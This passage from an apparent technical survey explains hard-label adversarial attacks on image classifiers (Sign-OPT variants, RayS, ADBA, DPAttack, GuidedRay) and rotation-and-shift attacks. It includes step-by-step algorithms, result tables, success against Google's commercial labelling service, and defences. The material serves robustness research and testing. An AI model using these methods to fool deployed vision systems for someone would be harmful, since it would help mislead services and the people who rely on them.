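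But g isn't convex even for the flat boundary in the two-value example. It is 1 at (1, 0) and 1.667 at (3, 4), which average 1.333, but at the midpoint, (2, 2), it is higher, at 1.414. More generally, because g depends only on direction, it can't be convex in any region where its slope isn't zero. The theorem therefore explains where the algorithm comes from but doesn't guarantee its speed in an attack. The bound also contains the factor of 1,180, so by a rough calculation it would become informative only after more than a thousand rounds, or over 200,000 queries, while the experiments stop at 20,000 queries.

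The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for attacks on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, using 1,000 pictures. The attacks with a surrogate all use Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Attack | Surrogate | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | No | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 19.52 |
| CGBA-H | No | 15.12 | 4.10 | 56.32 | 11.56 |
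| Sign-OPT | No | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | No | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | No | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | Yes | 42.40 | 5.84 | 55.42 | 11.66 |
| Prior-OPT | Yes | 18.13 | 4.03 | 49.84 | 19.80 |
| PARS-OPT | Yes | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |

Acceleration on its own had mixed results here. ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards in untargeted attacks, but it ended 22% closer to the original image in targeted ones. On Swin Transformer, it reduced the final distance from 9.90 to 7.21 in untargeted attacks and from 19.95 to 6.96 in targeted ones. With the same surrogate, PARS-OPT beat Prior-OPT in every column of the table. Its advantage was largest in long targeted attacks, where Prior-OPT had done worse than Sign-OPT.

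ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions, while Inception-v4's input images have 268,203 pixel values. This restriction made a bigger difference than acceleration did, but the comparison doesn't include Sign-OPT with the same restriction, so it can't separate the two effects. CGBA-H also restricts its directions, so comparing ARS-OPT-S with it is fairer than comparing it with Sign-OPT. In untargeted attacks, CGBA-H was well ahead of ARS-OPT-S after 2,000 queries and slightly behind after 10,000.

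Surrogates also helped more than acceleration in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which the researchers used as an ImageNet classifier. They counted an attack as successful if its ℓ2 distance was below 12.27, a typical change of about eight brightness levels per pixel value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of pictures and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. With ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, Prior-OPT succeeded on 73.4% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%, although neither surrogate was trained the way CLIP was.

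## Searching over signs with RayS and its successors

OPT and Sign-OPT can change some pixel values a lot and others hardly at all. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel value change by up to ε, so an uneven change usually leaves many values short of the limit. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, flips the signs in ever smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if it shortens the boundary distance. ADBA (2024) needs fewer queries to choose between flips. Two attacks from 2026, DPAttack (untargeted) and GuidedRay (targeted), look for a better starting direction.

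### How RayS works

If every entry of d is +1 or −1, the image x + r·d differs from the original by exactly r in every pixel value, except where clipping to [0, 1] reduces the change. The boundary distance g(d) is then an ℓ∞ distance, and the attack succeeds once g(d) is at most ε.

Chen and Gu expected good directions of this kind because the fast gradient sign method, the best attack on a linear score, always moves to a corner of the box of allowed changes, and earlier experiments had found that PGD mostly ends at corners too. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, go further, saying that earlier work proved the best solution lies at a corner. That is true of a linear loss, but a curved error region can first touch the box on one of the box's faces, where some pixel values have changed by less than the limit.

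For n pixel values there are still 2ⁿ directions, far too many to try, so RayS searches greedily:

1. It measures g(d) by binary search for the direction with +1 everywhere.
2. It cuts the direction into blocks of consecutive entries and flips all the signs in one block. This gives a candidate d′.
3. It submits one picture, x + g(d)·d′, at the old boundary distance. If the label is right, it drops the candidate and flips the next block instead.
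4. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. RayS measures the new distance by binary search and continues from d′.
5. After trying every block, it doubles the number of blocks. The first stage has a single block, and the last has one block per pixel value.

The check in step 3 is the same as Sign-OPT's and can also miss nearer errors, but RayS uses the result only to decide whether to drop the candidate.

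Suppose a linear classifier with weights 2, 1, 1, 2, −1, −2, 1 and −2 labels an image with eight pixel values, and the label becomes wrong once the weighted sum of the changes reaches 0.24. If every sign is +1, all the pixels increase by the same amount. The weights add up to 2, so the weighted sum grows by twice that amount, and the boundary distance is 0.24/2, or 0.12.

| Values flipped | Sum of weight × sign | Boundary distance | Result |
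|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.12 | Starting direction |
| 1–8 | −2 | No error in this direction | Rejected |
| 1–4 | −10 | No error in this direction | Rejected |
| 5–8 | 10 | 0.024 | Kept |
| 1–2 | 4 | 0.06 | Rejected |
| 3–4 | 4 | 0.06 | Rejected |
| 5–6 | 4 | 0.06 | Rejected |
| 7–8 | 8 | 0.03 | Rejected |
| 1 to 6, one at a time | 6 or 8 | 0.04 or 0.03 | Rejected |
| 7 | 12 | 0.02 | Kept |
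| 8 | 8 | 0.03 | Rejected |

At the end, every sign matches the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method would take the same step, but RayS has found it from labels alone. Each of the fifteen flips took one query to check, and only two passed. If a binary search takes ten queries, the whole search takes 45, including the first measurement, compared with 160 for measuring all sixteen directions. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attack could stop after the third flip, which brings the distance down to 0.024.

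A block can contain both right and wrong signs. After the third flip, value 7 has the wrong sign, but value 8, in the same block, has the right one. Flipping both makes the direction worse, so RayS can't correct value 7 until it flips values one at a time.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS reaches a direction that no single flip can improve. This is the best direction if the score is linear, but for a neural network, making several flips at once may lead to a better one. RayS also has no step sizes to tune.

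### RayS against ordinary and defended networks

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures for each network, using at most 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks.

| Network | ε | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
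| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet Inception v3 | 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% |

Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from the choice of distance. Chen and Gu acknowledge that Sign-OPT aims for a small ℓ2 distance, and they argue that none of the earlier attacks was optimised for ℓ∞. The query counts are also hard to compare, because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 183 queries and RayS 296, but HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only a fifth of the images, presumably the easiest.

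A second experiment tested five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. RayS could make up to 40,000 queries per picture. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that trades some accuracy on untouched pictures for robustness. The last three rows are methods presented as improvements on the first two. The "PGD, margin loss" column shows results for PGD using a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, instead of the usual training loss. All figures are accuracies at ε = 0.031, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

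| Training method | Untouched | PGD, usual loss | PGD, margin loss | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

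On the last three networks, RayS reduced accuracy 10 to 22 percentage points further than the better of the two gradient attacks, although it used only labels. These networks had looked more robust than TRADES under PGD but turned out to be less robust. On the first two networks, RayS reduced accuracy by 2 to 3 points less than the best gradient attack, so it is a good addition to PGD but a poor replacement for it.

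Chen and Gu also ran two attacks that use scores but no gradients, SignHunter with the usual loss and Square Attack with the margin loss. On the feature-scattering network, SignHunter left an accuracy of 67.3%, close to PGD with the same loss, and Square Attack left 55.3%, close to PGD with the margin loss. The choice of loss mattered more on this network than access to gradients, so misleading gradients can't be the whole explanation. Chen and Gu argue that a loss can be a poor guide to how close a picture is to being misclassified, while RayS compares boundary distances directly.

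They also averaged the boundary distances that RayS found over all the test pictures. The averages were 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but only 0.029 to 0.031 for the other three. This average doesn't depend on a choice of ε, but it still overestimates the true distance, because RayS may not have found the best direction.

### Comparing two flips with ADBA

RayS runs a binary search for every flip that passes the check. Wang and colleagues point out that this is wasteful early in an attack, when the boundary distance is usually far above ε and its exact value hardly matters. ADBA only estimates which of two flips is better.

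ADBA stores a radius r at which the current direction is known to give a wrong label. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, and queries both at r. If neither gives a wrong label, ADBA keeps the current direction. If only one does, ADBA moves to that one. If both do, it tries half the radius and then keeps halving the remaining interval until just one candidate gives a wrong label.

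Suppose r is 0.40 and the candidates' boundary distances are 0.25 and 0.33. ADBA queries both candidates at 0.40, where both labels are wrong, then at 0.20, where both are right, and then at 0.30, where only the first candidate's label is wrong. It keeps the first candidate and stores 0.30, after six queries. RayS would check the first candidate with one query, measure its distance to within 0.001 with about nine more, and reject the second with one, for a total of about eleven. RayS would then have a measured distance of 0.25, while ADBA has only an upper bound of 0.30.

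This can make ADBA switch to a worse direction. It would have done so here if the current direction's true boundary distance had been 0.22, because ADBA compares the candidates with the stored 0.40, not the true distance. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that guarding against this took twice as many queries for very little improvement.

A variant, ADBA-md, chooses the radius most likely to separate the two candidates. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the radius. If the candidates are independent, exactly one gives a wrong label with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = ½, so the best radius is the median of the boundary distances, which Wang and colleagues estimated in advance from other attacks. Each radius then separates the candidates half the time, so a comparison takes two radii, or four queries, on average.

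In practice, ADBA-md used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per pair. Wang and colleagues say that being close to four supports the calculation, but the average includes pairs that ADBA-md rejected after two queries, so it isn't a reliable test of independence. Two directions that each differ from the same parent by one block are probably far from independent.

In untargeted attacks on six ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, ADBA-md needed 35% to 58% fewer queries on average than RayS, with success rates of at least 99.3%. On ResNet-50, RayS averaged 1,244 queries, ADBA 769 and ADBA-md 686. RayS rejects most bad flips with one query, so the savings are smaller than the 2.5-fold reduction that comparing four queries with the ten in a binary search would suggest.

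### The link to the fast gradient sign method

In the eight-value example, RayS ended up with the signs of the weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that searches like RayS similarly approximate the sign of the gradient in neural networks. Their attack, DPAttack, builds on this idea.

Their first theorem concerns sign vectors drawn at random. Alignment here means the cosine of the angle between a sign vector and the gradient. For n pixel values, at least one of m random sign vectors has an alignment of ζ or more, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

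m ≥ ln(1/δ)·e^(Cnζ²)

where C is a constant of at least 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. With C = 1, an alignment of 0.1 and a probability of one half, the formula gives 0.693·e^30.72, or about 1.5 × 10¹³ samples.

That number is sufficient but much larger than necessary. If the gradient is spread over many pixel values, the alignment of a random sign vector is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018. About one vector in 67 million reaches an alignment of 0.1, so some 47 million samples would give an even chance of finding one. Random sampling is still impractical for larger pictures. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the exponent in the theorem grows from 30.72 to 1,505.

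This result describes blind guessing, although Liu and colleagues present it as a result about RayS without blocks. RayS keeps the signs it has already got right. If it could measure the boundary distance exactly, one pass over the 3,072 pixel values would be enough to correct every sign on a linear score. But RayS measures distances only to about 0.001. When all the signs are right and the distance is 0.031, flipping the sign on one of 3,072 equally weighted values changes the distance by only about 0.00002, which RayS would usually not detect.

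Flipping a block has a larger effect, provided that most of the gradient entries in it have the same sign, and neighbouring entries do tend to be alike. Suppose, in an idealised case, that the gradient is constant within each of 64 blocks of 48 values. A random choice of one sign per block then has an alignment with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. Three such choices, instead of 47 million, would give a better than even chance of reaching 0.1.

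The attack also doesn't need to get every sign right. In the linear example with 3,072 equal weights, the full signed step changes the score by 0.96. If only 60% of the signs are correct, the wrong 40% cancel an equal number of correct ones, which leaves one fifth of the full effect, or 0.19. That is still eleven times the typical effect of random signs. Real gradients are uneven, so the signs of the largest entries matter most. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs of the top 20–30% of entries right was enough to fool networks on more than 70% of pictures.

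A second theorem covers RayS with blocks. It bounds the number of final signs that match the gradient's, minus the number that don't, from below by

(‖∇L‖₁/G)·(1 − ϖ)

Here G is the largest possible size of a gradient entry, and ϖ is the total, over all stages, of how far the blocks RayS chooses fall short of the blocks with the most total gradient. The theorem is weaker than it looks because it assumes ϖ is small. The proof also treats the effect of flipping a block as if it depended only on the total size of the block's gradient entries, but in the eight-value example, the weights of values 5–6 and values 7–8 both have a total size of 3. After the third flip, flipping values 5–6 changes the sum by 6, while flipping values 7–8 changes it by only 2.

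Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they tracked the cosine between RayS's direction and the true gradient sign, and it rose as the attack used more queries. But the gradient at the original picture can't explain everything RayS finds, because an attack that only approximated the fast gradient sign method should not have beaten PGD on the three defended networks above. RayS measures the boundary, where the gradient may point in a very different direction from the gradient at the original picture.

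### DPAttack's starting direction

With +1 everywhere, the first picture that RayS submits is just a brighter copy of the original. DPAttack begins with a pattern that it derives from the picture's own frequencies, without any queries:

1. It converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels and cuts each into small squares, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to express each square as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
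3. For each wave pattern, it measures how much the strength varies from square to square.
4. It adds random amounts of each wave pattern, with more of those that vary more.
5. It transforms the result back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each pixel value's change.

Most photographs vary more in their coarse patterns than in their fine ones, so the resulting direction has patches of equal signs. Liu and colleagues chose this direction because networks seemed most sensitive to the frequencies in which pictures vary most. They added noise to one frequency at a time and measured the rise in the loss. For the transformer ViT, sensitivity correlated with variation at 0.81 to 0.93 across the three channels. They also report a strong correlation for ResNet-50, but it holds only for the two colour channels, at 0.91 and 0.96. The correlation was 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which the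 networks were most sensitive, so the explanation is doubtful for ResNet-50.

The start nevertheless works well on that network. The average distance to the boundary along it was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for a random start with Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's start. With a budget of 0.05, the attack is therefore close to success on many pictures before the search begins.

DPAttack then flips signs and compares pairs much as ADBA does, but it treats each unbroken run of identical signs as a block, because blocks of equal size would cut through the patches of the starting direction. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the starting direction for an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values. DPAttack also keeps a candidate that succeeded when its partner failed and compares it with later candidates.

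The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, on 200 pictures per network. One version of DPAttack uses the square size with the best average results, and the other chooses a size for each picture. CLIP classified photographs from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual contexts.

| Attack | ResNet-50, 50 queries | ResNet-50, 100 queries | ResNet-50, 500 queries | CLIP, 50 queries | CLIP, 100 queries | CLIP, 500 queries |
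|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 49.5% |
| DPAttack, fixed size | 51.5% | 62.0% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 65.5% |
| DPAttack, size per picture | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |

With only ten queries on ResNet-50, the fixed-size version succeeded on 37.0% of pictures, while RayS succeeded on 2.0% and ADBA on none. This comparison slightly favors the fixed-size version, because Liu and colleagues picked the size after seeing the results. The version that chooses a size for each picture can't compete at ten queries, because choosing the size takes about 15 on an ordinary network. Differences of a few percentage points mean little with 200 pictures. For example, HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell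 from 20.0% to 16.5% when its budget rose from 300 to 400 queries, which must be chance.

DPAttack's advantage over ADBA shrinks as the query budget grows. With 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, the version that chooses a size per picture had a success rate of 97.5%, compared with 93.5% for ADBA. The advantage was also small on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, at 48.5% against 45.0%. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, however, DPAttack succeeded on every test picture with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%.

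The effects of the starting direction and the search depend on each other. With 500 queries on ViT, the new start raised the success rate of ADBA's own search only from 75.5% to 77.0%. On the adversarially trained network, it lowered the rate from 45.0% to 37.0%. Combined with the search over runs, the same start reached 85.5% on ViT and 50.5% on the adversarially trained network. ADBA's equal blocks seem to break up the pattern that makes the start useful.

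### Targeted attacks with GuidedRay

DPAttack's initialization does not favour any particular class. That is fine for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must reach one class among a thousand, and most sign directions never reach it. GuidedRay takes its starting directions from reference images, which the classifier already assigns to the target class.

For an original x and a reference z, the direction is sign(z − x). It has +1 wherever the reference is brighter than the original and −1 wherever it is darker. Taking signs discards the sizes of the differences, so a path from the original in this direction may miss the reference. If two pixel values are (0.5, 0.5) in the original and (0.6, 0.9) in the reference, both signs are +1. The path then goes through (0.7, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.8) but never reaches (0.6, 0.9).

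*GuidedRay* measured how often such directions reach the target class anyway. It tested 200 distances along each direction, using 5,000 correctly classified pictures from each dataset.

| Dataset | Reference from the target class | Reference from another class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 10.1% | 0.5% |

A reference from the target class therefore makes success about twenty times as likely on ImageNet. Nine directions in ten still fail, so GuidedRay has to try many. It randomly alters the reference with noise, a rotation, a crop or a colour shift, and computes a new direction from each altered version. It tests each direction with one query, at a point as far from the original image in ℓ2 distance as the altered reference is. If the classifier returns the target label there, GuidedRay measures the distance to the boundary and continues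 with RayS's block flips. Otherwise it drops the direction, even though the target class might lie along it at another distance.

The variety of these directions matters more than their individual quality. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared sets of 200 directions that stayed close to the first one with sets that varied widely. The share of directions that reached the target class was similar, at 38.1% in the similar sets and 40.3% in the varied ones. But 98% of the varied sets contained at least one successful direction, compared with 73% of the similar sets, because similar directions tend to fail together.

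The paper reports that 47.2% of unaltered reference directions pass the one-query test on ImageNet, which doesn't fit its other figures. Every direction that passes has reached the target class, so this share should not be far above the 10.1% in the table. The lower figure fits better with the rest of the paper, where GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet pictures in up to 10,000 queries.

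The next table gives success rates for targeted attacks on 1,000 pictures per dataset, with one reference each. RayS didn't use the reference. BounceAttack, from 2024, estimates the normal to the boundary from random queries, as HopSkipJumpAttack does.

| Dataset and ε | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
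| | BounceAttack | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.4% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 16.6% |
| | BounceAttack | 0.4% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| | RayS | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
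| | BounceAttack | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| | RayS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay did best throughout, but the ImageNet tests allowed changes of up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. That is four times the limit in the untargeted tests of RayS, ADBA and DPAttack, and people can easily see changes that large. The comparison also leaves out CGBA-H and TEA, two of the stronger targeted attacks, although both aim for small ℓ2 distances.

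On ImageNet, finding a usable direction seems to be the main obstacle. With one reference picture of the target class, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 42.0% of the attacked pictures within 10,000 queries, and its success rate at 5,000 queries was almost as high, at 40.2%. Using ten reference pictures per target class raised the success rate at 5,000 queries to 71.4%, and using thirty raised it to 77.4%.

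The search that follows also matters, because when the researchers replaced RayS's orderly block flips with random ones, the success rate on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 69.5%, the same as BounceAttack's. In untargeted attacks, where almost any direction leads to some error, GuidedRay had little room to improve on RayS. On ImageNet at ε = 0.03, both succeeded on 67.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries. Adversarial training still stopped nearly all targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 networks trained this way or with TRADES, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of pictures after 5,000 queries, and none of the other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

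## Rotating and shifting images to cause errors

The attacks described so far choose a separate change for each of thousands of pixel values. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose only three numbers, which set the angle of rotation and the horizontal and vertical shifts. This cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 3%. The most damaging search tried hundreds of settings, while following the gradient of the loss was much less effective.

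### The transformation and its limits

With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the attack rotates the picture by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu pixels across and δv pixels along the other axis. The pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu
v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by θ = 30° and then shifting it by (2, 1) moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (10.66, 6). This position lies between pixels, so the program computes the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. It fills areas left empty at the edges with black.

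Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for their 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photographs.

These changes far exceed the usual limits on pixel changes, since even a one-pixel shift of a sharp black-and-white edge gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Engstrom and colleagues still call the results adversarial examples because people see the changed picture as similar to the original. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) objects that such rotations and shifts are typically large enough to notice, and looks for spatial changes that people can't see. This objection matters for an attacker who has to stay hidden, but not for a tester, who only needs the true label to stay the same.

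Whether it does at 30° depends on the pictures. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, suggest setting the limit by experiment, for example by finding the range of angles over which people take about the same time to label a picture.

### Three ways to search

Gradient search starts from a random setting of the three parameters and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each 1% of a parameter's range. It changes these parameters instead of the pixel values, and it needs the network's weights.

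Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 settings. The angles are 2° apart, and on CIFAR-10 the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart. Worst-of-k draws k settings at random and keeps the most damaging one.

Grid search and worst-of-k need only labels if the aim is to find an error, because the search can stop at the first wrong label. Ranking the settings by loss also requires the score of the true class. A tester who keeps only the setting with the highest loss can miss an error. Suppose one rotation of a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "fox" 0.45, so the label is wrong and the loss is 0.92. Another rotation gives "cat" 0.35 and every other class at most 0.30, so the label is right but the loss is higher, at 1.05.

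A grid search is practical here because there are only three parameters. Halving the grid spacing gives about eight times as many settings, which is still few enough to test. In a pixel attack, even two choices for each of thousands of pixel values would give far too many combinations to try.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives accuracies for networks with standard training. The last two rows are grid searches over only one kind of change.

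| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched pictures) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |

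By these figures, grid search had an attack success rate of 74% on MNIST, 97% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. Rotations alone caused more errors than shifts alone on all three datasets, and combining them caused far more than either.

Trying ten random settings caused more errors than 200 gradient steps on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random setting. It starts from a random setting and should improve on it, so a better-tuned version might cause more errors. But Yang and colleagues also found gradient search to be weak. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was 88.84% accurate under gradient search and 64.26% accurate under grid search. They had trained that network against the same gradient search, which may have widened the gap.

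Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, but this missing content isn't the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

The grid can miss errors that lie between its settings, so the worst case may be worse than these figures. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid of 7,500 settings on networks trained to resist rotations and shifts. Accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The drop could be larger on ImageNet, where the shifts in the grid are 12 pixels apart and a 2° rotation moves a point near the edge by about 5 pixels.

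### How many random tries are enough

Suppose that a share p of the allowed settings cause an error on some picture. One random setting misses all of them with probability 1 − p, and k independent settings all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5%, ten tries have a 40% chance of finding an error, and 45 tries have a 90% chance. If p is 1%, a 90% chance takes 230 tries. Finding no errors in a few tries is weak evidence of robustness, since a picture with a p of 26% still passes ten tries about 5% of the time.

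The formula applies to one picture, and p varies a lot between pictures, so using the average p overestimates how many pictures fail. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under one random setting was 60.93%, so p averaged about 39%. If every picture had that p, accuracy after ten tries would be 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%. Worst-of-10 accuracy was 20.13%, because many pictures have a much smaller p than the average. The difference is even larger on ImageNet, where the same calculation gives 1% and the measured accuracy was 47.83%.

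Evenly spaced settings can be more efficient than random ones, which may bunch together and leave gaps. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for JPEG compression, which has a single strength parameter, by measuring how widely CLIP's outputs spread across compressed copies of the same picture. Five evenly spaced settings came close to the maximum spread, while random sampling needed about 20. The paper didn't make this comparison for rotations and shifts, which together have three parameters, so trying five values of each takes 125 settings.

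### Why gradients mislead the search

A gradient search can miss errors because it stops at a nearby peak of the loss. Suppose a network mislabels a photograph only when it is rotated by 11° to 15°, but the loss also has a low peak at 4°, where the label is still correct. A gradient search that starts at 1° stops at 4° and misses the error, while a grid search that includes 12° finds it.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few pictures from each dataset, and found many such low peaks. MNIST digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is almost no help in guiding the search. They also plotted which angles fooled ImageNet networks for 50 random photographs. These angles often fell in several separate ranges, so a picture that is classified correctly at 5° and 15° may still fool the network at 10°.

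Pixel attacks seem to avoid this problem. Earlier work found that the loss peaks they reach tend to have similar heights, so it matters little which one a search finds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because these transformations have few parameters. A search that can change thousands of pixel values probably has more ways to keep increasing the loss.

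Some of the unevenness may come from how networks shrink pictures internally. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, call this problem aliasing. A layer that keeps the first of every two values turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the layer returns 1, 1. After a shift of two pixels, the output is 0, 0 again. Real layers do more than this, but the example shows how the output can alternate as a picture moves steadily in one direction.

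### Robustness to pixel changes doesn't carry over

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks adversarially trained with ℓ∞ pixel attacks. On MNIST, this training made the network much easier to fool with rotations and shifts. Its accuracy under grid search was 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network. Shifts seem to be responsible, since the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 34.13% under shifts alone, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary network, while the two did about equally well under rotations alone. On CIFAR-10, both accuracies under the full grid were very low, though the adversarially trained network did slightly better, at 6.02% against 2.80%.

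*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that the two kinds of robustness nearly exclude each other in a simple two-class problem. Each picture is a grid of features, and one feature in a known position is a good guide to the class. A classifier can resist small ℓ∞ changes by relying on that feature, but shifts of up to 3 pixels can move it to any of 49 positions, where the classifier can't tell it apart from the other features. The MNIST result is consistent with this explanation, but a proof about such a simple problem doesn't show that real networks face the same conflict.

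Engstrom and colleagues also added PGD pixel changes to rotated and shifted pictures, and the losses in accuracy roughly added up. If a pixel attack alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and rotation alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proves that in another simple setting no linear classifier can do better than trivial accuracy against the combined attack. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

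### Training and voting as defences

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long, because each update needs ten forward passes through the network instead of one, but still only one backward pass.

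They also tried voting, which needs no new training. The classifier labels several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The table gives accuracies under grid search. "Wider limits" means that training used rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13% of the image size.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST, voting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
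|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 18.80% | 2.80% | 7.85% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random settings | 95.79% | 95.32% | 58.90% | 69.65% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 96.95% | 69.17% | 77.33% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, wider limits | 97.88% | 98.47% | 71.15% | 81.52% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

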